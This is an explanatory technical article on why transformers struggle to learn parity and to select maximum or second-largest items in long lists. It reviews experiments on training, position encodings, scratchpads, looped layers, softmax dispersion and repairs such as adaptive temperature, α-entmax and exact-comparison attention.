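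There are only 256 different 8-bit strings. The researchers drew examples at random, so the largest training set contains each string about 256 times, and the network processed each string about 2,048 times. The test examples come from the same 256 strings, so at this size the test does not measure generalisation. The network, which had more than three million weights, only had to memorise 256 answers.

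The failure comes from training, not from a lack of data or expressivity. The networks saw every possible input many times, and for any fixed input length, a feedforward network can compute parity from the fraction of 1s.

Training did not find even a crude approximation of parity. A network that computed majority, which the same design learned as a separate task, could answer "even" for eight-bit strings with at least four 1s and "odd" for the rest, and be right 64% of the time. Of the 163 strings with at least four 1s, 99 are even, and of the other 93, 64 are odd. The accuracy of this shortcut falls to 57% at 32 bits and 52.5% at 256 bits.

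However, the experiment tested only one training recipe, with the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, fixed at 0.001. Other recipes do better at this length. Chiang and Cholak recount that Rumelhart and colleagues trained an ordinary feedforward network on parity from random weights in 1986. Some of Hahn and Rofin's two-layer transformers also learned parity at lengths of up to 30 bits.

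### Control tasks that share parts of parity

The other tasks in the suite help to narrow down the cause, because each shares something with parity.

| Task | Bits or items that determine the answer | Did networks learn it? |
|---|---|---|
| All or any (are all the bits 1, or is any bit 1?) | every bit | yes, at 256 bits |
| Majority | every bit | yes, at 256 bits |
| Parity | every bit | no, not even at 8 bits |
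| Parity of hidden positions | the same two bits in every input | yes, but in at most 1 run of 25 at each size from 64 bits |
| Lookup | one item, at a position named in the input | yes, at every size |
| All or any of named positions | two or three bits, different each time | only up to sizes between 16 and 64 |
| Parity of named positions | two or three bits, different each time | no |

The results on majority show that the networks can combine information from every bit, and the results on lookup show that they can pick out a single item. The results on parity of hidden positions show that they can learn to compute the parity of two bits, at least on short inputs. The grading for that task is generous because only one of the 25 runs at each size has to succeed. Those runs cover five training-set sizes with five random starts each.

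In the most informative control, the input lists the bits and then names two or three positions, and the answer is the parity of the bits at those positions. At most three bits affect the answer, so its average sensitivity is low and Hahn and Rofin's theory does not predict failure. The networks could look up bits at named positions, and they could learn the parity of two bits at fixed positions, but they did not learn to do both together.

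A likely reason is that learning part of a parity does not improve accuracy, as in the search for a hidden subset. For the task of reporting whether two named bits are both 1, Altabaa and colleagues drew the bits so that the two answers were equally common, which makes each bit a 1 about 71% of the time. A network that finds only one of the two bits and reports its value is then right 79% of the time, so learning half of the task already improves accuracy. For the parity of two random bits, a network that finds only one is right 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

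Another result from the suite suggests that the problem is a lack of intermediate feedback. The networks failed to learn to tell whether a list of connections in a graph contained a particular one when the loss covered only the final answer. When Altabaa and colleagues also scored a yes-or-no answer after each connection and put the question before the list, networks solved the task at every size except 128, where the best run reached 87%. They did not try the equivalent for parity, scoring the running parity after each bit.

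### Strings of up to 256 bits

In a separate experiment, Altabaa and colleagues trained networks on a mix of 8-, 16-, 20-, 24- and 32-bit strings and tested them at 19 lengths up to 256 bits. They combined three network sizes, from two layers with 64-entry vectors to eight layers with 256-entry vectors, with nine ways of encoding position, including no encoding. They trained each of the 27 configurations from five random starts. To pass, a single trained network had to stay above 90% accuracy at every length.

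The transformers passed the all, any and majority tasks in at least one of the 27 configurations. With some position encodings, they also passed the task of computing the parity of hidden positions when those positions were among the first 20. They didn't pass the task of computing the parity of the whole string in any configuration.

We can infer little about length generalisation in particular from this result, because a network also had to solve all five training sizes to pass. Earlier experiments show what happens when a network does fit short strings.

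### Earlier networks that fitted short strings

Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, trained transformers with up to four layers and 32-entry vectors on 10,000 strings of up to 50 bits, all with an even number of 1s. After each symbol, the network had to predict which symbols could legally come next. The end marker was legal only when the number of 1s so far was even, so the network had to track parity at every position. A string counted as correct only if every prediction was right.

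The transformers got 68.7% of the strings of up to 50 bits right and none of those of 51 to 100 bits. The 68.7% reflects much higher accuracy per position, about 98.5% on a 25-bit string if errors are independent. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a type of recurrent network, scored 100% in both ranges.

Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, had much less trouble with short strings. They took four LaMDA models, Google language models already trained on ordinary text, and trained them further on a million parity examples. The models had between 244 million and 64 billion parameters. After 20,000 updates on strings of 10 to 21 bits, accuracy was near-perfect at those lengths but fell quickly on longer strings. Model size made little difference.

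Anil and colleagues then varied the number of 1s while keeping the string length fixed at 30 bits. They trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones and tested on strings with 1 to 30. Accuracy was 100% for the numbers of 1s seen in training and no better than guessing for the others. They conclude that the models count the 1s and then apply thresholds to the count, much as the 1986 feedforward network does, so learning the answers for 10 to 20 ones doesn't help with 21.

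They also found that accuracy on short strings does not predict accuracy on long ones. Models with the same architecture, training data and final loss had very different accuracy on longer strings when trained with different learning rates or batch sizes.

### Why the results on short strings disagree

In all of these experiments, a transformer that answers in a single pass fails on strings much longer than those it was trained on. The results for short strings conflict, and the experiments differ in several ways at once.

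| Study | Starting weights | Bits | Answers scored | Weight updates | Result at training lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altabaa and colleagues | random | 8 to 256, one length per network | last position | 2,048 | failed at 8 bits |
| Chiang and Cholak | random | varied | one position | varied | failed |
| Hahn and Rofin | random | 4 to 30, one length per network | one position | up to 100,000 | some runs succeeded |
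| Bhattamishra and colleagues | random | up to 50 | every position | varied | 68.7% of strings |
| Anil and colleagues | trained on text | 10 to 21 | final answer | 20,000 | near-perfect |

The experiments differ most obviously in the amount of training. Anil and colleagues trained for about ten times as many updates as Altabaa and colleagues, and Hahn and Rofin for up to 50 times as many. In Hahn and Rofin's runs, the loss dropped to zero suddenly, so a run that stops early can look like a failure even if it would have succeeded with more training.

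Scoring every position also makes it easier for the network to start learning, because a 50-bit string then includes the parity of its first bit, its first two bits and so on, and the network can learn the short prefixes before the long ones. If training scores only the final answer and uses strings of a single length, the network gets no easier examples.

Pretraining may also help, because a pretrained model already has heads that locate and compare symbols. None of these experiments changes just one of these factors on parity, so we can't tell how much each contributes. The way the researchers picked their best run cannot explain the failure at 8 bits, because Altabaa and colleagues also needed only one success in five.

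### Position information

Parity does not depend on the order of the bits, but Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that a network cannot compute it if its only information about position is that each symbol attends to itself and earlier symbols. In a string of only 1s, every position averages identical vectors, so it gets the same result whatever the attention weights are. Every later layer also receives identical vectors, so the network gives the same answer after three 1s as after four, however large it is.

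One experiment trained small transformers to tell even lengths from odd ones in strings of one repeated letter. A position code that alternates between +1 and −1 gave 100% accuracy both at the training lengths and on strings up to twice as long. Standard codes, which don't repeat every two positions, gave 1.3% accuracy or less at the training lengths. These networks had no residual connections, which carry each position's old vector forward, so they had to solve the task through attention.

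Chang and Bisk (2024) ran a larger test of position codes in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, using two tasks closely related to parity. In the first, the string repeats a single letter, and at each position the model must give the number of letters so far, modulo 10. In the second, the string mixes several letters, and at each position the model must give the number of times the letter at that position has appeared so far, modulo 4. A count's value modulo 4 determines whether it is odd or even, so the second task includes a form of running parity.

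The table gives the best accuracy from five runs of a four-layer network. For the count modulo 10, the training strings had 50 symbols and the longer strings had up to 100. For the count modulo 4, the limits were 64 and 128.

| Position information | Modulo 10, training length | Modulo 10, longer | Modulo 4 per letter, training length | Modulo 4 per letter, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8% | 11.8% | 97.4% | 91.8% |
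| Sine waves added to the input | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.2% |
| Learned vector for each position | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 97.3% |
| Rotated queries and keys | 11.8% | 11.8% | 98.5% | 39.8% |
| One number for the position | 100% | 12.1% | 98.2% | 54.6% |

Rotating queries and keys fails on identical letters for the reason Bhattamishra and colleagues give. The rotation changes the attention weights but not the values, and the average of identical values is the same whatever the weights are. Chang and Bisk found that networks with this rotation could learn the task at the training length only if the string began with a special start symbol.

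The perfect scores on longer strings do not show that those networks learned to count. Chang and Bisk found that a network can solve the task at each position by looking up the first symbol and taking the difference between the two position numbers modulo 10. They also started the numbering of each training string at a random value, so every position number in the longer test strings had appeared in training. This shortcut doesn't work for parity, where the 0s between the 1s also take up positions. The task with mixed letters is closer to parity, but the count of each letter stayed within the range seen in training, so only the length of the string was new.

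Position information is therefore necessary for parity across lengths, but it isn't enough to make training succeed. Chiang and Cholak's training runs failed even with the position codes from their hand-built solution. To see why, they varied the one weight in their hand-built network that computes the fraction of 1s. The loss was zero at the correct value of 1 but oscillated so rapidly on either side that gradient descent would have trouble reaching that value. None of the nine position encodings that Altabaa and colleagues tried helped either. Missing position information cannot explain their models' failure at 8 bits, because the fraction of 1s is enough to determine parity at a fixed length.

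### Scratchpads

Scoring every entry of a scratchpad gives the network intermediate feedback that it would not get from scoring only the final answer. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) even calls scratchpads necessary for transformers to solve parity efficiently. With a scratchpad, the network still has to find the right bit at every step.

Anil and colleagues found that their models learned to write correct scratchpads for short strings but not for longer ones. On a string longer than any in training, the models made mistakes both in the extra steps and in the early steps, which they got right on short strings.

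One difficulty is that the distance to the right bit depends on the length of the string. If the running parities follow directly after a string of *n* bits and a separator, the model has to look back *n* places for each next bit. A model trained only on strings of up to 20 bits has never had to look back 40. Anil and colleagues removed this difference by padding every string to the same length. This helped, but the models still did badly on longer strings. They conclude that this was mainly because the other symbols in the input distracted the models.

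More recent scratchpads make the lookup explicit:

- **Pointers.** The scratchpad in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) has three parts at each step: the position of the next bit, the value of that bit and the parity so far. The network can find the bit by matching its position number and then combine it with the previous parity. After 2,000 training iterations with a limit of 30 bits, networks could handle longer strings, but results at lengths such as 55 bits depended on the random start.
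- **Shared position numbers.** *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) uses position coupling, which gives related symbols in the input and the scratchpad the same position number. The network can then match numbers instead of measuring a distance that changes with the length.

Anil and colleagues got better results without further training when they put a few worked examples in the prompt of a 128-billion-parameter model. They rephrased parity as a coin that people either flip or leave alone, and the model wrote the coin's state in a scratchpad after each person. Given examples with only a few flips, it could continue the pattern for 20. When they combined the examples with further training, the error rate per step stayed roughly constant as the scratchpad got longer. With further training alone, it rose abruptly beyond the training lengths.

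### Recurrence and looped layers

A recurrent network can store the running parity in its memory, so it need not search for earlier results. In Bhattamishra and colleagues' experiments, very small LSTMs were enough for parity. In Chang and Bisk's experiments, single-layer recurrent networks and LSTMs kept counting modulo 10 perfectly on longer strings.

Newer recurrent networks did much worse overall on the counting tasks than older ones. Chang and Bisk tested S4, Mamba and RWKV, which update their memory by matrix multiplication or by taking a weighted average of old and new information, so they can process a whole string in parallel during training. Older networks also apply a nonlinear function at each update, and Chang and Bisk suspect this makes them better at counting.

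A transformer can have a form of recurrence if it applies the same layers repeatedly. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reuses one block of layers for an adjustable number of passes and adds the original input back in before each pass so the network doesn't lose it. The number of sequential steps can then grow with the input's length while the number of weights stays the same. In principle, such a network could carry out the left-to-right program for parity, one bit per pass.

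*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) sets the number of passes equal to the number of input symbols. Training begins with inputs of 3 symbols and raises the limit in stages to 12, so the network gets easy examples first, as it would from short prefixes. The loss covers only the final answer, so the network has to learn the intermediate steps without direct supervision. Test inputs longer than 12 symbols require more passes than the network made in training, which gives small errors more chances to build up.

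Reusing the same layers in a loop does not guarantee that a transformer learns a step-by-step method. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) finds that the pressures of training, not layer reuse itself, determine whether repeated passes settle on a stable result.

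## Experiments on finding the maximum, and attempts to repair softmax

The proofs guarantee that a softmax head fails to find the maximum on a long enough list, but they don't specify the length. Veličković and colleagues measured this with a network in which information can move between items only through a single attention head. They chose the maximum because softmax is a smooth approximation of picking the highest score, so no selection task suits attention better.

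### One head trained on up to 16 items

Each item has a random priority between 0 and 1 and one of ten random classes. The network has to predict the class of the item with the highest priority, so random guessing is right 10% of the time. A small feedforward network turns each item's priority and class into a vector of 128 numbers. The head averages these vectors, and another feedforward network predicts a class from the average.

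Veličković and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starts, each for 100,000 updates on batches of 128 sets. To help the networks handle larger sets, they trained on a mixture of sizes, from 5 to 16 items, and penalized large weights. The test sets held up to 16,384 items, with priorities from the same range as before.

| Items | Average gap between the top two priorities | Accuracy at temperature 1 | Accuracy with adaptive temperature |
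|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.059 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 64 | 0.015 | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| 256 | 0.0039 | 81.3% | 82.1% |
| 1,024 | 0.00098 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 4,096 | 0.00024 | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| 16,384 | 0.00006 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

Accuracy falls slowly at first and is still 97.1% at 32 items, twice the largest training size. By 16,384 items it is close to chance.

The gap column shows how the difference between the highest priority and the next shrinks as the list grows. With *n* random priorities between 0 and 1, the average gap is 1/(*n* + 1).

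As a rough model, suppose the score rises linearly by 100 points between priority 0 and priority 1. A lead of one point makes the winner's weight 2.7 times its rival's, so only rivals within about 0.01 of the top priority get comparable weights. Among 16 items there is usually no such rival. Among 1,024 there are about ten, and among 16,384 about 160. Their classes are random, so the average that reaches the output network contains all ten classes in similar amounts. This head would need a score range 256 times as large to stay equally sharp on 256 times as many items.

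### Adapting the temperature to the entropy

The last column of the table shows the result of a repair that changes only the temperature, after training. It uses the entropy of the attention weights, −Σ *p* ln *p*, which is 0 when one item has all the weight and ln *n* when all *n* items have equal weight. Lowering the temperature always lowers the entropy unless the scores are all equal. For each input, the head does the following:

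1. It computes the weights at temperature 1 and their entropy *H*.
2. If *H* is at most 0.5, it keeps these weights, because they are already concentrated.
3. Otherwise it sets the temperature to 1/(−1.791 + 4.917*H* − 2.3*H*² + 0.481*H*³ − 0.037*H*⁴), but never above 1, and computes the weights again.

An entropy of 2, for example, gives a temperature of 0.48.

Veličković and colleagues fitted this formula to sets on which a trained head had given the top score to the wrong item. When the right item has the top score, the best temperature is always zero, so those sets can't show how the temperature should vary. On the sets that the head ranks wrongly, the right item gets no weight at temperature zero and close to 1/*n* at very high temperatures, and its weight is highest somewhere in between. For each set, they tried temperatures up to 10 in steps of 0.1 and kept the one that gave the right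 item the most weight. They then fitted the formula to these temperatures.

They expected that setting the temperature to zero would lower accuracy, so they didn't do it. They argue that a head becomes sharp by growing large weights, and that large weights encourage overfitting, which makes the wrong item more likely to get the top score.

The gains are statistically significant at every size from 64 items up, but they are small, at most 3.9 points (at 1,024 items). One reason is that the formula never multiplies the scores by more than about 2.4, whatever the entropy. In the rough model above, that makes up for a list about 2.4 times as long, but 4,096 items are 256 times as many as the network saw in training. The dispersion theorem also still applies, because the temperature stays above a fixed minimum. Veličković and colleagues describe the method as ad hoc.

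### Multiplying the scores by log *n*

The entropy formula reacts to how spread out the weights are. An older repair reacts only to the number of items. Chiang and Cholak proposed it for a task they call FIRST, which asks whether the first bit of a string is a 1. Their hand-built network for this task has one working head, which gives the first bit a score of *c* and every other position a score of 0. With *n* positions, including the start marker, the first bit's weight is

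exp(*c*) / (exp(*c*) + *n* − 1).

The output is half this weight, positive if the first bit is 1 and negative if it is 0. The sign is always correct, but the output shrinks towards zero as the string gets longer. Multiplying all the scores by ln *n* turns exp(*c*) into *n* to the power *c*, which grows with the number of competing positions.

| Positions | Weight on the first bit, *c* = 5, no scaling | *c* = 1, scores × ln *n* | *c* = 2, scores × ln *n* |
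|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 53% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.15% | 50% | 99.999% |

With scaling, a score of 1 is enough to keep half of the weight on the first bit at any length, and any higher score makes that share approach 100% as the string grows. Trained transformers had failed to extend FIRST to longer strings, and Chiang and Cholak found that scaling fixed this. It also improved machine translation of sentences longer than those in training.

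The repair suits FIRST because the first bit's lead over the other bits doesn't depend on string length. It is far too weak for maximum retrieval, because going from 16 to 4,096 items triples ln *n* but makes the average gap between the top two priorities 241 times smaller.

Later versions let the network learn how strongly to scale the scores. Scalable-Softmax (Nakanishi, 2025) multiplies them by a learned constant times log *n*. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* tested this idea on a 120-million-parameter language model by learning a separate multiplier for each head. The heads learned very different patterns, and a multiplier proportional to log *n* fitted many of them poorly. Raising log *n* to a power set separately for each head fitted consistently better.

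### Attention maps that give exact zeros

*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* also replaces softmax itself with α-entmax, a function that Peters and colleagues introduced in 2019. It gives item *i* the weight

max(0, (α − 1)*sᵢ* − τ)^(1/(α − 1)),

where *sᵢ* is the item's score and the threshold τ takes whatever value makes the weights add up to one. An item whose score falls below the threshold gets a weight of exactly zero. As α approaches 1 the function becomes softmax, and larger values of α produce more zeros. The paper uses α = 1.5, for which the weight is the square of max(0, *sᵢ*/2 − τ).

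For the example list at the start, with scores of 3, 2 and 1, this gives weights of 0.83, 0.17 and 0. If the top item leads every rival by at least 1/(α − 1) points, it gets all the weight. At α = 1.5 that is a lead of 2 points, however many rivals there are, and even a lead of 1 point over tied rivals leaves the top item more than a quarter of the weight. Softmax needs a lead that grows like ln *n* to keep most of the weight on the top item.

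This removes dispersion when the lead stays fixed, but not the difficulty of maximum retrieval, where the lead shrinks. The next table shows the top item's weight in a long list whose scores are evenly spaced.

| Gap between neighbouring scores | Softmax | α-entmax, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 100% |
| 1 | 63% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 26% |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 6% |

As the list gets longer, the top item's weight falls more slowly with α-entmax than with softmax, but it still falls. A head trained on 16 items therefore still fails to find the maximum on some longer list unless its scores spread out further.

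Exact zeros also have a practical benefit. Duarte, Couceiro and Treviso (2026), in *EntmaxKV*, point out that a model can skip items with zero weight without changing its output, whereas skipping any item under softmax always discards some weight. They use this to avoid reading most of a long context at each step of text generation.

*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* also introduces an adaptive version, ASEntmax, which multiplies the scores by δ + β(log *n*)^γ before applying α-entmax. Each head computes β and γ from its own input, and γ can be negative, which softens the attention as the input grows. This helps because the range of random scores widens with *n*, so a fixed temperature can leave too few items with any weight.

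The paper's results on associative recall, where a model must return the value stored with a given key, show why both parts matter. The models were trained on sequences of 64 tokens.

| Tokens in the test sequence | Softmax | Scalable-Softmax | α-entmax | ASEntmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 97.8% | 98.3% | 92.7% | 99.6% |
| 16,384 | 80.2% | 90.6% | 66.8% | 99.0% |
| 65,536 | 3.0% | 26.7% | 9.3% | 95.3% |

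Zero attention weights alone did worse than softmax at 4,096 and 16,384 tokens. This is probably because a zero sometimes falls on the right item, where softmax would have left a trace for later layers to use. No method worked on sorting at eight times the training length.

On maximum retrieval, ASEntmax still had 62.7% accuracy at 4,096 items, which Mohsenvand cites as the best published result at that size. This is far above the original softmax network's 22.6%, but the two networks may not be comparable. The ASEntmax paper's experiments on synthetic tasks use small transformers in which half of the heads favour nearby positions, while the softmax network has a single head and no position information.

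Veličković and colleagues mention other ways to avoid dispersion but did not test any of them on maximum retrieval. Sigmoid attention, which weighs each item separately, does not disperse, but they warn that it makes ranking items harder. Other designs remove excess attention explicitly or restrict a head to nearby items.

### Ranking errors too small to matter in training

Lowering the temperature, multiplying the scores and setting small weights to zero all leave the order of the scores unchanged, so none of them can move the right item to the top. Mohsenvand examined how much of the failure comes from ranking errors by separating dispersion from resolution, a head's ability to tell two close priorities apart. A head whose scores contain small errors gives the top score to the wrong item once the gap between priorities is smaller than the errors.

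In the card game SET, dispersion occurs without the other problem. Each card has several attributes, such as colour and shape, and three cards form a set if every attribute is either the same on all three or different on all three. Given one card in hand, the layer scores pairs of cards on the table to decide whether any pair completes a set with it. A correct pair scores higher than the nearest wrong one by the same margin however many cards are on the table.

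Mohsenvand first set the layer's weights by hand. The layer began to fail at 48 cards when the temperature was tuned for 8, and at 256 cards when it was tuned for 32. Lowering the temperature in step with the growth in the logarithm of the number of pairs kept the layer right at every size up to 364 cards. The accuracy of layers trained on 8 cards fell to 72.0% at 364 cards. Multiplying their scores by 2, 4 and 8 raised accuracy to 83.1%, 98.7% and 99.7%, and taking only the highest score, equivalent to a temperature of zero, raised it to 99.8%. These layers had learned to rank the pairs almost perfectly, but the fixed temperature reduced their accuracy on larger sets.

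Mohsenvand expected the same of maximum retrieval, and before the test forecast in writing that a softmax-trained network read at zero temperature would be at least 95% accurate at 4,096 items. The network was 36.3% accurate at zero temperature, up from 17.6% at its normal temperature. Veličković and colleagues had predicted that accuracy would fall at this step.

The cause is that the scores depend slightly on the class. Within each class, a higher priority always gives a higher score, but each class has its own fixed offset. Across 20 trained networks, the offsets were 1.9 to 6.0 thousandths of the priority range. If one class has an advantage of 0.003, an item of that class with priority 0.997 scores higher than an item of another class with priority 0.999.

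Training on at most 16 items does little to remove such an error, because the top two priorities are within 0.003 of each other in only about 5% of sets of that size. At 4,096 items, about a dozen other items are typically within 0.003 of the top priority. As the list grows, the model almost always selects the highest-priority item of the favoured class, so accuracy falls towards 10% even at zero temperature.

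To check that the offsets explain the errors, Mohsenvand simulated sets of random priorities, added each network's class offsets and picked the item with the highest total. At 4,096 items, this rule's accuracy was on average within 0.5 points of the network's accuracy at zero temperature, and the two accuracies had a correlation of 0.99 across the 20 networks.

These networks come from Mohsenvand's replication of the experiment by Veličković and colleagues, and the replication did not reproduce the published accuracy. It fell up to 18.5 points below the published curve under one reading of how the original penalised large weights, and up to 11.4 points below under the other. Mohsenvand therefore compares other methods with the published curve and uses the replication only to find the cause of the failure. The original networks may have had smaller offsets, so their accuracy at zero temperature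 may not be 36.3%.

Mohsenvand describes a third failure, carried error, which affects networks that apply the same layer repeatedly. Small errors in the numbers passed from one round to the next build up until the network picks the wrong item. This failure doesn't arise in a network with a single attention step.

### Comparing priorities inside the layer

Mohsenvand's solution to the resolution problem is a layer called cold attention, which compares items instead of using learned scores as a proxy for comparison. For each item, the layer counts the other items that outrank it, and the maximum is the item with a count of zero.

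For each candidate item, a learned test decides whether to count each rival item. The test's inputs are whether the rival's priority is higher, the rival's class and the candidate's class. The layer adds up the rivals that pass for each candidate and chooses the candidate with the smallest total. A yes-or-no test has no slope for gradient descent to follow, so training uses straight-through estimation, which computes the answer with the exact test and the gradient with the slope of a smooth sigmoid.

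This layer trained on the same sets of 5 to 16 items. Across ten random starts, its accuracy never fell below 99.95%, even on sets of 16,384 items. It erred only on sets whose two highest priorities were equal in the computer's arithmetic.

The layer extends to larger sets because what it has to learn does not depend on set size. The test has only 200 possible inputs (two outcomes of the comparison, times ten classes for each of the two items), and small sets contain all of them. In all ten runs, the learned test did not depend on the classes, and it counted every rival with a higher priority and no others. The count is also a whole number, so it is as exact for 16,000 rivals as for 16.

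Even with exact comparisons, a network can fail if it counts the results softly. Mohsenvand trained another network on the same comparisons, but with a sigmoid in place of the yes-or-no test and a softmax over the counts. Its accuracy fell to 42% at 4,096 items. The sigmoid adds a small amount to the count for each rival that should add nothing, and in these networks the average amount varied between classes by 0.0012 to 0.0027. Over 4,096 rivals, that adds up to between 5 and 11 counts, while the largest item and the next truly differ by only one. With the same trained weights but an exact test and count, the networks were right on at least 99.96% of sets at every size.

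| Network | Accuracy at 4,096 items |
|---|---|
| Softmax, as Veličković and colleagues published it | 22.6% |
| Softmax with adaptive temperature | 24.9% |
| ASEntmax, as Mohsenvand cites it | 62.7% |
| Mohsenvand's softmax replication, temperature as trained | 17.6% |
| The same replication at zero temperature | 36.3% |
| Exact comparisons, soft count | 42% |
| The same weights, exact count | at least 99.96% |
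| Exact comparisons, exact count during training | at least 99.95% |

The last five rows show that neither zero temperature nor exact comparison is enough alone. The layer compares two priorities with ordinary computer arithmetic, whereas an attention head has to build the comparison from learned vectors. So the result doesn't show that training can make a standard head's scores precise enough to rank thousands of close priorities. Comparing all pairs also takes more computation, since 16,384 items form about 268 million ordered pairs, while a single head computes 16,384 scores.

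### Exact selection does not solve systems of parity equations

Mohsenvand also built a more general version of the layer, which keeps a record for each pair of items and repeatedly updates it by looking at every possible third item. It can decide some problems about whether a set of conditions can all hold at once, such as 2-SAT, where each condition requires at least one of two statements to be true. Three copies of the layer, trained from different random starts on problems with at most 16 variables, made one mistake in total on problems with 500 variables.

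Mohsenvand proves that the layer cannot do the same for systems of parity equations over three variables. Each equation says whether the sum of three unknown bits is odd or even, and the question is whether any choice of bits satisfies them all. For example:

- *x* + *y* + *z* is odd
- *x* + *y* + *w* is odd
- *u* + *v* + *z* is odd
- *u* + *v* + *w* is even

Any three of these equations have a solution, but all four together do not. Every variable appears exactly twice, so the four left-hand sides must add up to an even number, but the right-hand sides add up to an odd one.

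A computer can easily solve such systems by adding equations to eliminate variables. The layer only checks whether pairs of variables are consistent with each third one, and in large systems the contradiction may not show up in any small group of variables. Atserias, Bulatov and Dawar proved in 2009 that for any fixed number of variables, there is a solvable system and an unsolvable one that no method tracking only that many variables at a time can tell apart. Mohsenvand's theorem applies their result to the layer, for any weights and any number of repetitions.

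In the experiment, each of 20 layers with random weights gave exactly the same output for a solvable system and the unsolvable system paired with it. The theorem assumes that the layer receives no information about the order of the variables. It therefore doesn't cover a version that received position numbers, but that version still could not fit even its training examples.

Like computing the parity of a bit string, this problem involves odd and even sums, but the bits are unknown and the task is to find out whether any values satisfy the system of equations. A method that adds known bits perfectly may have no way of combining equations about unknown ones.

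The theorem does not rule out computing the parity of a string whose order the layer knows. For each pair of positions, the layer could record whether the stretch between them contains an odd or even number of 1s. It could then combine two neighbouring stretches by checking their records, since the combined stretch has an odd number of 1s if exactly one of the two does. Each round can double the length of the stretches, so 1,000 bits would take about ten rounds. This shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

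## The second-largest item: proofs and experiments

A head that scores each item independently of the others cannot select the second-largest item in every set. In {1, 2} the second-largest item is 1, so 1 must score higher than 2. In {1, 2, 3} it is 2, so 2 must score higher than 1. Softmax doesn't remove the contradiction, because the ratio between two items' weights depends only on their scores, so adding a 3 leaves the ratio between the weights of 1 and 2 unchanged.

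Finding the maximum never requires a model to favor 1 over 2 in one set and 2 over 1 in another, since 1 is not the maximum of any set that contains 2. Apart from dispersion and limited resolution, attention scores that rise with an item's priority work for every set. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that 151 small models trained to output the largest of several numbers all learned this rule. They attend exponentially more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. Their accuracy averaged 99.9%, and removing the part of the scores that depended on position left it at that level.

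### What a single layer can still do

The contradiction shows that one fixed ranking cannot select the second-largest item, but a layer can sometimes calculate it from several heads. For a list of exactly three items, one head can return the maximum, another the minimum and a third the average. Subtracting the maximum and the minimum from three times the average gives the second-largest item.

Longer lists need position information. The positions are numbered from 0 in binary. For each binary digit, one head finds the highest priority among the positions where that digit is 0, and another finds the highest where it is 1. The feedforward network takes the lower priority from each pair, then the highest of these.

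In the list 9, 1, 5, 4, the positions are numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11 in binary. The last digit separates {9, 5} from {1, 4}, whose maxima are 9 and 4, so the smaller is 4. The first digit separates {9, 1} from {5, 4}, whose maxima are 9 and 5, so the smaller is 5. The larger of 4 and 5 is 5, the correct answer. The method works because the half without the largest item contains nothing larger than the second-largest, and at least one digit puts the top two items in different halves.

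This takes 4 heads for 4 items, 12 for 64 and 20 for 1,024. Doubling the list adds two heads, so a layer with a fixed number of heads can do this only up to some list length.

### Excluding the maximum in a second layer

A second layer removes the need for extra heads. The first layer finds the maximum and lowers its score, and the second selects again. Take the three items from the beginning, with priorities 3 for B, 2 for A and 1 for C, and a temperature of 0.25. The first layer returns a weighted average of the priorities, 2.98, to every position. The feedforward network at each position then compares its item's priority with 2.48, half a point below that average, and subtracts 20 times any excess from the item's score.

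| Item | Priority | Penalty | Score in the second layer | Weight in the second layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 3 | 10.4 | −7.4 | 0.00 |
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.98 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.02 |

The second layer correctly selects A. The half-point tolerance allows for the error in the softmax average, but it also excludes any other item within half a point of the maximum. With priorities drawn at random between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, the network would exclude the second-largest item in 15% of lists of 16 items, 47% of lists of 64 and 92% of lists of 256.

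Exact ties make "second-largest" ambiguous. In {5, 5, 3}, no item has exactly one other item above it, so none fits the earlier description. The answer is 5 if we sort the list and take the second entry, or 3 if we want the second distinct value. The plan above returns 3 because it penalises both 5s.

If the largest item, 5, appears twice, the network has to exclude one copy and keep the other to return 5 as the second-largest, so the first layer must identify a position. Softmax gives the tied items equal weight and returns the average of their positions, which may match neither one. Unique-hard attention avoids this by picking one of the tied items.

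A different two-layer plan handles ties without a tie-breaking rule. In the first layer, each position finds the highest priority among the other positions. The second layer takes the smallest of these results. In {5, 5, 3}, every position finds a 5, so the answer is 5. In {9, 1, 5, 4}, the position holding 9 finds 5 and the others find 9, so the answer is also 5. Near ties cause little trouble, because a small error in the first layer causes only a small error in the answer. However, each position needs a position code distinct enough to keep it from attending to itself.

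Without position information, softmax attention can't count copies. If we duplicate every item in a list, the numerator and denominator of each head's average both double, so the average stays the same. A network of any depth therefore gives the same answer for {3, 5} and {3, 3, 5, 5}, although the second entry in descending order is 3 for the first and 5 for the second. One solution is to add a marker that appears once in every list and receives some attention, like the start marker in Chiang and Cholak's parity network.

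### Why the aggregator has to carry two numbers

Graph neural networks, which pass messages along the links of a graph, face a similar problem. Each node combines messages from any number of neighbours, in no particular order, usually with a fixed aggregator such as the sum, the mean or the maximum. In *Learnable Commutative Monoids for Graph Neural Networks*, Ong and Veličković analyse when a network can use one aggregator to imitate another.

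An aggregator can be described as a commutative monoid, which is a set of values with a rule for combining any two of them. The order and grouping of the values don't matter, and combining any value with the neutral value leaves it unchanged. Numbers form a commutative monoid under addition, where the neutral value is 0, and under the maximum, where it is minus infinity.

Second-smallest numbers alone don't form one, since we can't always get the second-smallest number of a set from those of its halves. Pairs do:

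1. Turn each number *x* into the pair (*x*, ∞).
2. To combine two pairs, sort their four numbers and keep the two smallest.
3. At the end, report the larger number of the pair.

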